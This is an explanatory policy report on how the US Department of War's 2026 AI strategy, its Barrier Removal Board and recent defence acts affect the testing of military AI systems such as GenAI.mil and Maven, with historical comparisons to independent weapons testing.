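The board is part of the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the same day as his innovation memo. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) sets out a plan to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force and starts seven "pace-setting projects". One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help plan campaigns and manage battles. Each project has a single leader and six months to reach a first demonstration by its intended users.

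Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He didn't define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. He also gave no evidence for the comparison, which may hold for a tool that sorts email but not for one that helps choose targets.

Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with AI companies to have their newest models deployable within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The order concerns commercial models, so it would affect the drone-video classifier only if engineers built it on one. The 30 days have to cover delivery, integration, security approval and any testing, and Hegseth set no minimum for the testing. A month may be enough to test a chatbot that drafts memos, since automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight,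 but a trial with ordinary analysts takes longer to arrange.

The CDAO must also report each month to the deputy secretary and Michael on how quickly the seven projects deploy their systems and complete their operational cycles. It ranks a larger group of AI projects by speed and impact. Other measures cover how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and Hegseth wants these figures to mainly determine which projects get more money.

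He didn't ask for test results in any of these reports. The classifier's project leader could tell Michael every month how many units had received the software and how fast, without mentioning that it finds only 45% of vehicle frames in haze. The CDAO could close this gap by counting accuracy as part of a system's effect on missions, since Hegseth left that measure for the office to define.

### How the Barrier Removal Board works

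The strategy has only one sentence on the board, which requires Michael to establish it and the board to meet monthly. Hegseth named no members, so Michael doesn't have to include a tester, a lawyer or anyone from the office responsible for the rule under discussion. In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, reported by Air University, Hegseth described a "barrier removal SWAT team" inside Michael's office, which suggests that Michael's staff do most of the work.

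Hegseth also didn't explain how a complaint reaches the board. The most likely route is the monthly progress report, where a project leader can tell Michael directly which rule is holding up the project. Hegseth was more precise about data. An office that refuses a CDAO request for data has seven days to justify this to Michael, who either settles the matter or takes it to the deputy secretary.

Hegseth did list the kinds of "blockers" he wanted to eliminate:

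- restrictions on data sharing
- authorities to operate
- test and evaluation, and certification
- contracting
- hiring and talent management
- other policies that slow experimentation and fielding

He didn't distinguish a test that is slow because nobody has booked the range from one that is slow because the system keeps failing. He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and in the speech he called barriers such as test and evaluation "operational risks". On that view, a month of testing endangers troops, and officials should compare that danger with any the test might reveal. The comparison is reasonable, but it requires estimating both dangers, and nobody knows how bad the fault is before the test.

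Once a complaint reaches the board, the board can waive "non-statutory requirements". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that this covers any such requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The strategy doesn't specify when a waiver is justified or when it expires. It also doesn't require the board to record its reasons or consult the rule's owner, whom the Defense Digital Service had to ask first under its old waiver procedure.

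The board can also escalate a problem for immediate resolution, and Hegseth said in his speech that such problems go to the deputy secretary. He gave no examples, but they would probably include disputes with offices outside Michael's control and rules that only the deputy secretary can waive. The deputy secretary can't set aside a statute either, although some statutes allow exceptions. For example, the defence act of December 2025 bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek but lets the Secretary make exceptions for research and evaluation.

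The department does not appear to have published the board's membership, its minutes or any waiver it has granted, so it is unclear how many test requirements the board has waived, if any. Hegseth didn't require the board to disclose any of this to Congress or the public. The White House set stricter terms in June 2026, when it let agencies make exceptions to a new rule on ending contracts with certain companies. Those exceptions last a year at most, and the head of the agency must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

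### Sorting the rules

Whether the board can waive a test rule depends on who made the rule. The table sorts the main ones.

| Rule | Source | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's approval of test plans and its report before full production, for major programmes | Statute | No |
| Assessment of major AI systems by January 2028 | Statute | No |
| Notice to Congress when the department waives its autonomous weapons policy | Statute | No |
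| Security policy for AI, covering threats such as data poisoning | Statute requires the policy, but the department writes it | Not the whole policy, but perhaps individual rules in it |
| Testing of AI across the national security agencies | Presidential memorandum | Probably not |
| Senior officials' review of autonomous weapons | Department directive | Probably only through the deputy secretary |
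| Independent test set, data card and model card | Department manual | Yes |
| The CDAO's test frameworks | Guidance | Programmes can already ignore them |

Suppose the classifier's programme manager wants to field it by the end of the month. It has done well over desert, but the independent test set contains no snow, and filming and labelling winter footage would take six weeks. The department's manual on operational testing of AI requires tests to include unfamiliar conditions, but the manager could ask the board to waive that requirement. If the board agreed at its next monthly meeting, units could have the classifier soon afterwards, without anyone having tried it on snow.

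Now suppose the classifier is part of a new drone that the department is buying as a major programme. The board could waive the same line of the manual, but DOT&E could still refuse to approve a test plan that left out snow. The board also can't waive the Director's report to Congress or dictate its contents. So for a major programme outside the new software pathway, the law protects the Director's judgement even if the board waives the written method behind it.

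Among the December 2025 act's other limits, section 1507 stops the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams that support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a specified certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These include red teams, which attack a system as an enemy would. The section could prevent a repeat of part of the 2025 staff cuts, but it doesn't protect the people who test whether a model can recognize objects such as trucks.

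Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the department's AI, covering threats such as data poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the policy was due 180 days after the act became law, so the deadline fell in mid-June 2026. A report to Congress was due by 31 August. The board can't excuse the department from having a policy, but it might waive one of the policy's rules for a particular system.

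Statutes can also speed up approval. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who grant cloud software authority to operate, so an official who wanted longer to examine a doubtful product would now face a legal deadline.

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, is not a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the defence acts, explain that three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and three before fielding. Michael's post is in the first group but not the second. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for an urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the December 2025 act, the department must then notify Congress within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, describes the weapon and estimates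 how long the waiver will last.

Nobody has to send Congress such a notice when the board waives a test for the classifier, which only flags trucks for a human analyst. But an analyst's report can lead to a strike, so missing or misidentifying a truck could still be deadly.

### The president's rule on testing

In June 2026 President Trump added a testing requirement that is neither a statute nor department policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. It directs them to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, much as Hegseth had. But it also states that rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, "shall be implemented". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious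 AI Governance* describes this as a deviation from earlier guidance.

The board's power over "non-statutory requirements" can't extend to a presidential memorandum, despite the literal wording, because Hegseth can't give Michael a power to overrule the president that he doesn't have himself. But in practice the memorandum gives weaker protection than this suggests. The president didn't specify how much testing is enough, so the board could waive the snow test and argue that the remaining tests were rigorous. Nobody could use the memorandum to challenge that in court, because it creates no enforceable rights, and the president can withdraw it at any time.

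The memorandum may matter more for the methods it orders. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and the security of sensitive networks, a leading role in developing standard TEVV methods within 120 days, by early October 2026. Two White House officials were to review the methods before any publication. The NSA isn't part of Michael's organisation, so officials who aren't responsible for his delivery targets could influence how the department tests AI. Outsiders may never read the methods, because the memorandum allows classified versions.

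It also requires AI to be "robust", meaning able to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. A classifier that works over desert but fails over snow isn't robust in this sense.

### What field experiments can miss

Hegseth's strategy favours "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get AI early, give feedback within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He told the CDAO to write criteria for robust experimentation, and one of the seven projects develops simulations. His data rules could also help testers. For example, an Army team with no footage of snow might get some from the Air Force within weeks, when before it might have waited months for permission.

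This approach gets the classifier to real analysts early. But feedback from users reveals some kinds of error much better than others.

Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 10,000 frames, 72 of them correctly, when 100 frames actually show a vehicle. Its users will soon notice the 18 false alarms, because each one wastes their time. They have no reason to notice the 28 vehicle frames it missed, because the classifier is meant to save them from watching the rest of the footage. Those 28 are spread among 9,910 unflagged frames, or about one in 354. An analyst who checked 500 unflagged frames at random would expect to find one or two, too few to show whether the model misses a tenth of the vehicles or a third.

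Testers avoid this problem by using footage in which people have already marked every vehicle. Field experiments can supply new footage for this test set but can't replace it. Updating the classifier only in response to complaints might even make it worse, since the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make it flag fewer objects.

### A new meaning for Responsible AI

The strategy also changed what the department means by Responsible AI. The earlier approach covered a system's whole life, from identifying risks at the start to monitoring it after fielding. Hegseth's section on the subject, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", deals with the political slant of models and the conditions companies put on their use.

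He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become another primary criterion for buying models. He also wanted models free of company usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. In his speech, he defined Responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and lawfully.

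A generous reader could fit much of the old approach into that definition. A classifier that reports an empty road when a convoy is on it isn't truthful, and security testing still counts as testing. But Hegseth's strategy doesn't mention reliability in unfamiliar conditions, users who trust a system too much, or monitoring after fielding. A benchmark for objectivity probably wouldn't catch a model that fails in haze, though it might catch a chatbot that slants its answers about politics.

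Hegseth did not cancel the department's AI Ethical Principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, so the few people left in the Responsible AI Division may have to revise their own safeguards. But three weeks earlier, an act of Congress had required the department's new assessment framework for AI models to cover compliance with ethical principles. Another section of the act calls for testing standards for publicly available models in classified settings, and the Congressional Research Service lists fairness, safety and accountability among the qualities that this testing must evaluate.

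### Critics and defenders of the strategy

*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a George Washington University law article, criticises the board most directly. It argues that the strategy wrongly treats governance and speed as a trade-off. By labelling testing and security approval as blockers, the department has turned governance from a baseline into something a programme can negotiate away.

The article also objects to the new contract terms. If a company can't restrict how the military uses its model, the government has to manage more of the risk itself. Contracting officers must judge "model objectivity" without a method for doing so, and retirements, buyouts and layoffs have reduced their number. The article concludes that the gap between the power to waive rules and the capacity to oversee the results puts the integrity of procurement at risk.

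The department's defenders have mostly talked about delivery. When the strategy came out, GovCIO quoted Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, was more practical in Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026). He said the move under Michael had made AI more prominent and had let the office concentrate on delivery, partly because it no longer needed its own business office. Sharing administrative staff is a saving that takes nothing away from testers, but it doesn't address the article's objection about who decides that a test isn't worth the delay.

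The article is right about rules that exist only as department policy, though these were never as solid as the word "baseline" implies. A Secretary could always change them, and the Defense Digital Service's directors had granted themselves waivers for years. The board makes waivers routine and puts them under an official whose superiors judge him by speed. This is more worrying than the waiver power itself, which any large organisation needs for rules that make no sense in a particular case. The department could answer much of the criticism by publishing its waivers, or at least sending them to Congress.

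### Congress's assessment team

Congress passed its own plan for assessing AI shortly before Hegseth issued his strategy. Section 1533 of the December 2025 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), creates a team led by the head of the CDAO. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, with performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements. It must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a tool for choosing targets would presumably face harder tests than one for booking travel.

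The law sets these deadlines:

| Date | What the department must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Chosen organisations to lead on AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Closed the team, after naming a successor |

The department does not appear to have announced whether it met the first deadline. It must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, and Basumallik and colleagues see these briefings as a chance for Congress to check on progress. But because the deadline runs from completion, the department would never have to give the first briefing if it never set up the team. The briefings cover the department's progress in carrying out the section, and the law doesn't require them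 to include test results for individual systems.

A system counts as major only if it meets three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose failure to resist an attack could do serious harm. It must have at least 500 users in the department each year. It must also support military operations or the department's other functions, as nearly every system in use does. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to assess the classifier if only 60 analysts in one drone unit use it, but the department must assess it by January 2028 if 600 analysts across the Army use it and it runs on a network important enough to meet the first condition.

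Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, with the gravest consequences, may have very few users. They also criticise vague terms such as "governance structures". They object to the long wait for the framework because companies release new frontier models many times a year. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the department could field and replace several generations of a model before the framework exists.

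The advocacy group ARI was more positive, arguing that oversight "can't be ad hoc" as AI becomes more embedded in defence. The section is more secure than the policies Michael's board can waive, since only Congress can remove the duty to assess. The content of an assessment is less secure, because the team writes the framework and could set an easy standard, or later relax a hard one, without breaking the law.

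The section also sets no consequence for a system that performs badly. The department could assess the classifier in December 2027, record that it fails in haze, and keep using it. The team's duty to develop a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI is the part most likely to produce a real veto. If the team required approval before fielding and let the reviewers refuse, the department would have something close to a gate for AI systems of every size. The law doesn't specify who would give that approval.

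### The CDAO as judge of its own products

Putting the CDAO in charge makes sense because it already leads assurance policy, has built test tools and deals with the companies that supply commercial models. A team without those connections might take a year to get access to the systems it had to evaluate. The law also brings in the armed services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff, the chief information officers and the services' acquisition executives. They know where the AI is, which the department has struggled to establish.

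The CDAO will help decide how strictly the department assesses systems that the CDAO itself buys, builds and promotes. Section 1533 also makes it the lead for business systems that use AI and has it issue department-wide guidance on commercial models. The CDAO's head reports to Michael, whose office also has a seat on the team. If the framework required a snow test that would delay a pace-setting project, Michael would oversee the official who wrote the requirement, receive the monthly report on the delay and run the board that hears complaints about it.

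Congress seems to have wanted this mixture, since it defined the team's purpose as both evaluating AI models and enabling their rapid development or purchase. The named members don't include DOT&E or the services' operational test organisations, but the Secretary can add any components he considers appropriate.

The Secretary could also separate the two jobs without a new law. The CDAO's team must write the framework, but he is responsible for assessing major systems and could assign that work to DOT&E or the services' testers. The framework must also include a procedure for accepting assessments by other government agencies, which could provide outside judgement at little expense. Either arrangement would let the CDAO use its expertise without assessing its own work, provided the outside testers had enough staff.

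### What the next defence act would change

Congress is working on the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The summaries from the two armed services committees list no change to section 1533, but both chambers' bills would add rules on AI.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would again make the CDAO responsible for both speed and safeguards. Section 1512 tells it to create a "Rapid Deployment Framework" that covers speed, security and governance in bringing models onto the department's AI platforms. Another section would have the test resource centre list test sites across the country, including private ones, and allow it to set up regional test hubs. This would address delays by adding places to test, which is safer than removing tests.

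The House bill would also create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that the programme would cover problems from testing and procurement as well as from operations. If the department also recorded its testing waivers, it could more easily learn whether systems with waived tests fail more often.

Harrigan's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would go further, requiring the Secretary to report on specific deficiencies in the CDAO's structure, staff qualifications and impact, and have the office set measurable benchmarks for its duties. It would also give the office, which has trouble filling its existing posts, the large new job of preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human experts.

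None of this had become law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version a week earlier, in a 50–46 procedural vote. POGO (2026) reported in September that negotiators from the two chambers were about to start work, possibly using the Senate committee's text. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a November spending summary, still refers to the act by its Senate bill number.

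The bills differ most on what the Barrier Removal Board could later waive. The Senate Armed Services Committee would write the review of autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into statute, including requirements for validation and testing. The House would order the department to update its own policies within a year, with rules on testing and on rapidly revalidating systems. The House version covers AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force, which could include the classifier. Its revalidation rules would help with retrained models that nobody has tested. But the department would write the details as policy, so the board might still be able to waive them.

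## How were the AI systems fielded since 2022 tested?

AI is already in wide use while Congress and the department argue over the rules. About three million people can use commercial chatbots through GenAI.mil. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command uses the Maven Smart System. Public evidence about both systems mostly concerns security, speed and numbers of users, with few figures on how often they are wrong.

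### What GenAI.mil's security checks cover

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, a government version of Google's Gemini, which the CDAO had selected, according to Google Cloud (2025). Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using it immediately.

The department's launch announcements cite one approval, Impact Level 5. Impact levels indicate how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be, and level 5 is the highest for unclassified data. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok cleared the same level before they joined the portal on 31 August 2026.

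A former defence official who took part in such tests described the process in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's computing, builds a separate environment for the model. This requires finding computing power, tracking users' permissions and anticipating their requests. The NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The official called the work "arduous".

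These checks address a real danger. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that officials had worried commercial chatbots would store what users typed and train on it. OpenAI says that data on the portal stays in the government environment and doesn't train its public models. But a secure chatbot can still make mistakes, such as leaving the most important paragraph of a maintenance regulation out of a summary.

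The same approval covers software that users make themselves. In March 2026 Google added a tool for building AI agents, which carry out tasks without instructions at each step (Kelly, *Gemini for Government*, 2026). A research and engineering official said the following month that users had already built more than 100,000 agents (Nextgov, *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). All of them had authority to operate at Impact Level 5. Testing each agent for an hour would have taken 50 people a year, so the person who built an agent was probably its only tester.

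### Do the chatbots give good answers?

The Department of War does not appear to have published a test of GenAI.mil's models on military tasks. In its launch announcement, the department said that Gemini draws on Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but it gave no error rate with or without the search.

One defence official told DefenseScoop (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*) that Gemini seemed to draw on stored web pages by default, which was "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Users could switch the setting off, but the official said they had received no training and wouldn't know to look for it. A Google representative sent DefenseScoop a document about how the company selects its sources but didn't answer specific questions.

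Testers could settle this disagreement in a few days. They might ask the model 500 questions about military regulations with the web setting on and another 500 with it off, then have experts grade the answers without knowing which setting was used. The model might get 50 wrong with the setting on and 30 with it off. If the setting made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. Someone in the department may have run a test like this, but the research and engineering office, which is responsible for the portal, did not answer DefenseScoop's questions.

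The first users gave mixed reports. An infantry corporal used Gemini to write standard procedures for his company and said it covered points he hadn't considered. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, but they lacked military terminology. An official complained that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot that the department was retiring. A later review in DefenseScoop found that agents couldn't reach users' email or internal files, were awkward to share, and ran out of capacity on large tasks.

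A short trial with a few dozen staff officers would probably have exposed most of these faults before launch. The department could reasonably answer that releasing an imperfect tool for drafting memos does little harm, and that users would find faults faster after a wide release than in a trial. That argument works for faults users notice at once, such as an awkward sharing menu, but it is weaker for a plausible mistake in a rifle range safety plan, which a tired sergeant might miss.

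The portal had more than two million users in one week of September 2026 (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). So many people probably wouldn't use it if it were useless, though they were also following Hegseth's instructions. The number of users doesn't indicate how many errors the portal makes.

### What the red-teaming could measure

The CDAO has also used red-teaming, an organised attempt to make a model fail. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran one such exercise on military medicine for the office, and the department announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

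Clinicians can spot a dangerous summary that an engineer might think was fine. But we can't calculate a failure rate from 800 findings without knowing how many answers the participants checked. The rate would be one in five if they checked 4,000 answers, but only one in a hundred if they checked 80,000. The exercise explored possible uses almost a year before GenAI.mil opened, so it could inform later tests, but there was no launch for it to delay.

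The CDAO's Responsible AI staff also worked on a toolkit for generative AI. A toolkit can help a project team plan its tests, but the team still has to run them.

### Did testing delay any release?

The public timetable of GenAI.mil gives some idea of what can hold up a model.

| Model | Earlier date | Arrival on GenAI.mil | Known events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial release in February 2026 | April 2026 | Several weeks of use in preview |
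| ChatGPT | Expected in early July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Security testing |
| Grok | Planned for early 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Security approval |
| Claude | Promised at the December 2025 launch | Not added by 31 August 2026 | Contract dispute |

ChatGPT is the most likely case of a release delayed by testing. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan to add the model on 9 February, and in June a company official still expected a launch in early July. It launched about eight weeks after that, following what Nextgov described as months of security testing. The tests probably contributed to the delay, but neither the company nor the department has said a particular result caused it. Building the environment or finding enough computing power could also have taken longer than planned.

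Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the department eight weeks after its commercial release, nearly twice Hegseth's 30-day target. A Google executive presented this as fast, and by the department's standards it was. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, found that an authority to operate routinely takes the services three to six months or longer. Some users tried the model in a preview before its general release. This could have caught serious faults, though Nextgov's account doesn't mention what they found.

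Accounts differ on when Grok joined the portal. Breaking Defense wrote in February that it had been added three days before Christmas, but Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the department's own news service, dates the launch to the end of August. Breaking Defense may have mistaken the December agreement with xAI for a release, since Grant's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military* gives early 2026 as the planned date for adding Grok.

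The department kept Claude off the portal because of a contract dispute unrelated to testing. Its maker, Anthropic, wanted terms that would stop the department from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled the designation illegal. Vincent's account of the dispute mentions no test in which the model performed badly.

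### Maven's exercises and accuracy

Maven is a real system similar to the drone-video classifier, and the name refers to two connected things. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs models that search imagery for possible targets, which people then assess. The software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows commanders information from many sources together.

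The Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the platform through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one evening in 2020 when an AI program scanned satellite pictures and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Exercises like this resemble operational testing because real users have to make the whole process work. Unlike operational testers, the people running them also wanted to develop the system and had no duty to report its failures to Congress.

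CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from a Georgetown University research centre, reports the best-known result, which is that the corps matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. This result doesn't measure how many tanks the software missed.

Press accounts from early 2024 reported that, in tests, analysts working with the corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's training data consisted largely of desert scenes, and it did worse in other surroundings, as the classifier does in snow. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many images the testers used, or whether they counted missed objects, false alarms or both. The models have probably changed since then.

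The department knew of this fault before it had spent years relying on Maven, and the figures were public two years before Feinberg moved to make the system permanent. The main safeguard was to have a person check what the software found, which works only if people have enough time.

People checking targets may now have less time for each one. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the department added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. She said the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. If one person spent ten minutes checking each target, 1,000 targets a day would require about 21 eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would require about 104. The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but they may depend on checks that someone else had to rush.

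The strongest evidence of Maven's usefulness comes from combat. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. This measures how much the system helped the military do, but judging its accuracy also requires knowing how many of its suggestions were wrong and how many of those errors people caught. The inspector general's classified report on Maven might contain these figures.

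On 9 March 2026, Feinberg ordered the department to make the platform a programme of record, with its own stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September (DefenseScoop, 2026). Every combatant command was already using it. Formal status often brings more testing requirements, but a software programme that starts now may qualify for the new pathway that exempts it from the initial operational test. The department is also finding new uses for the platform, including supply chains and budgets, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026). Testing how well it finds tanks would not show how well it forecasts a shortage of spare parts.

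### What the contracts required

Testers have a stronger position when the contract sets a standard the company must meet. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. The four Department of Defense purchases were Maven, NIPRGPT, an Army targeting system called Cyclops, and Project Linchpin, which provides AI infrastructure and testing services for the Army. GAO warned that the sample can't represent all government purchases.

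Maven officials told GAO that the department first funded the project without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They found they couldn't hold companies to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. A contractor who had never promised that the classifier would find vehicles in haze could deliver a model that found 45% of them and still expect payment.

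The project began years before the CDAO existed, so the merger doesn't explain those early contracts. The officials attributed them to pressure for speed. They also sensibly gave small contracts to several companies and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. A company could therefore lose the work because of a bad test result, although GAO doesn't describe a case where that happened.

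Under the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan, the CDAO was to develop a toolkit to help buyers write good contract terms, with standard clauses on testing and performance monitoring. The toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025. Two months earlier, the department had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Agreements of this flexible kind do not always include the usual protections, so officials have to decide which ones to add. GAO looked at these four agreements less closely and doesn't describe their terms on testing.

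The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, runs a set of performance tests on the leading models on its own chatbot platform. It tracks the results over time, partly to see whether new versions are worth their higher prices. GenAI.mil's models could be tested in a similar way, although there isn't a standard test for every use of AI.

### Why missing results prove little

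These systems may have been tested without the results being published. A report on the conditions in which Maven misses tanks would help an enemy hide them, and companies may want to keep results about their models confidential. Officials may also find a fault and never write it down. GAO found an example at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. Its staff knew the model had trouble telling different types of dwellings apart but had not documented this.

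The need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold test results for Maven than for GenAI.mil. The department could publish how often a chatbot misstates an unclassified travel regulation without revealing much. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it tested the models and was satisfied with the results, released them despite poor results, or didn't measure their accuracy.

Test results don't transfer easily between services in the department either. Courtney found that each service sets its own standard of evidence for judging an AI system. If the Air Force approved a model that predicts engine faults and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's results.

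A new rule may produce better records. On 31 August 2026, the day ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal, the department's Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a software instruction that took effect eight days later. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction requires components to verify before deployment that an AI capability's performance benchmarks are sufficient, and to keep monitoring them while it is in use. The instruction deals mainly with software development, so it is unclear whether officials will apply it to the next chatbot on GenAI.mil. If they do, they will need evidence of performance as well as security, unless the Barrier Removal Board waives the requirement.

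## What do other arrangements show about keeping testers separate?

Few test results for the department's AI systems are public, so outsiders can't tell whether a more independent tester would have changed them. Older American weapons are easier to study because Congress separated one group of testers from the developers in 1983, and auditors later examined the effect.

### Why Congress created DOT&E

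The problem was familiar well before 1983. GAO's *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation* (1979) reviewed the developmental testing of six weapons with an estimated total cost of $12 billion. It blamed inadequate testing on the expense, difficulty and time involved, but also on a belief that bad results could delay or endanger a programme. An official who believes that can protect a programme by postponing its hardest test, without falsifying any results.

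The Pentagon's central test organisations all have roots in a single office, according to a history in the department's magazine Defense AT&L (2014). Congress gave operational testing its own director after reports that the officials overseeing those tests had conflicts of interest. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) explains that the reports linked these conflicts to inadequate tests and to new weapons that performed poorly in the field.

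Live-fire testing stayed under Research and Engineering, and the best-known testing dispute of the decade began there.

### The Bradley dispute

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, supervised testing for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. He doubted that the Bradley's aluminium armour would stop Soviet munitions, and feared that a hit would ignite the fuel and ammunition stored inside with the crew. According to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, he believed Army officials were avoiding full tests to protect the programme's budget.

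GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) supported much of his complaint. The Army's first phase of tests did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or the likely casualties, and the test conditions made the vehicle look safer than it was. The official who monitored the tests reported that the Army had avoided a catastrophic loss by aiming away from critical areas.

The Army replied that it had planned the tests jointly with the Secretary's office, which approved the plan and sent observers. *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the Army's case, calls the process "open and above board". Both accounts could be true, because an outside office can approve a plan and watch every shot without noticing, or objecting to, where the gun is aimed.

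The Army began a second phase of tests in March 1986, then suspended it because of a disagreement with the department, according to a second GAO report, *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). Much of the argument was about where to aim. The Army proposed to draw an ellipse around the middle of the vehicle and let the test director choose points inside it. Its analysts claimed that 68% of shots aimed at the centre would land inside the ellipse.

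GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) describes a mistake in the statistics that an official in the Secretary's office found. If shots scatter in a bell curve, 68% land within one standard deviation of the centre when measured in one direction, such as left to right. To land inside the ellipse, a shot must also be close enough vertically, and only 39% land inside it. In combat records, 29% of hits from one type of rocket-propelled grenade were inside the ellipse.

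The Army's method would therefore have put too many shots in the middle of the vehicle. This mattered because of a controversy about designers moving less vulnerable components towards the middle. GAO found no evidence that the Army meant to bias the tests, but thought its method probably would. A team testing the drone-video classifier could make the same honest mistake by taking most of its frames from midday footage of open roads.

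The Army's testers eventually began choosing shots at random within certain limits, a method they took from the Board on Army Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. GAO didn't consider this a complete answer, because random choice wastes scarce vehicles and makes no use of what experienced testers know. It suggested choosing some shots at random and others by judgement.

The dispute also delayed testing. In a wider programme of live-fire tests on armoured vehicles, the first of the originally scheduled tests began almost two years late. GAO blamed this largely on a long argument between the Secretary's office and the testers about objectives and methods. The aircraft tests in the same programme had no such conflict and were delayed less. Outside oversight can evidently be slow when nobody settles disagreements.

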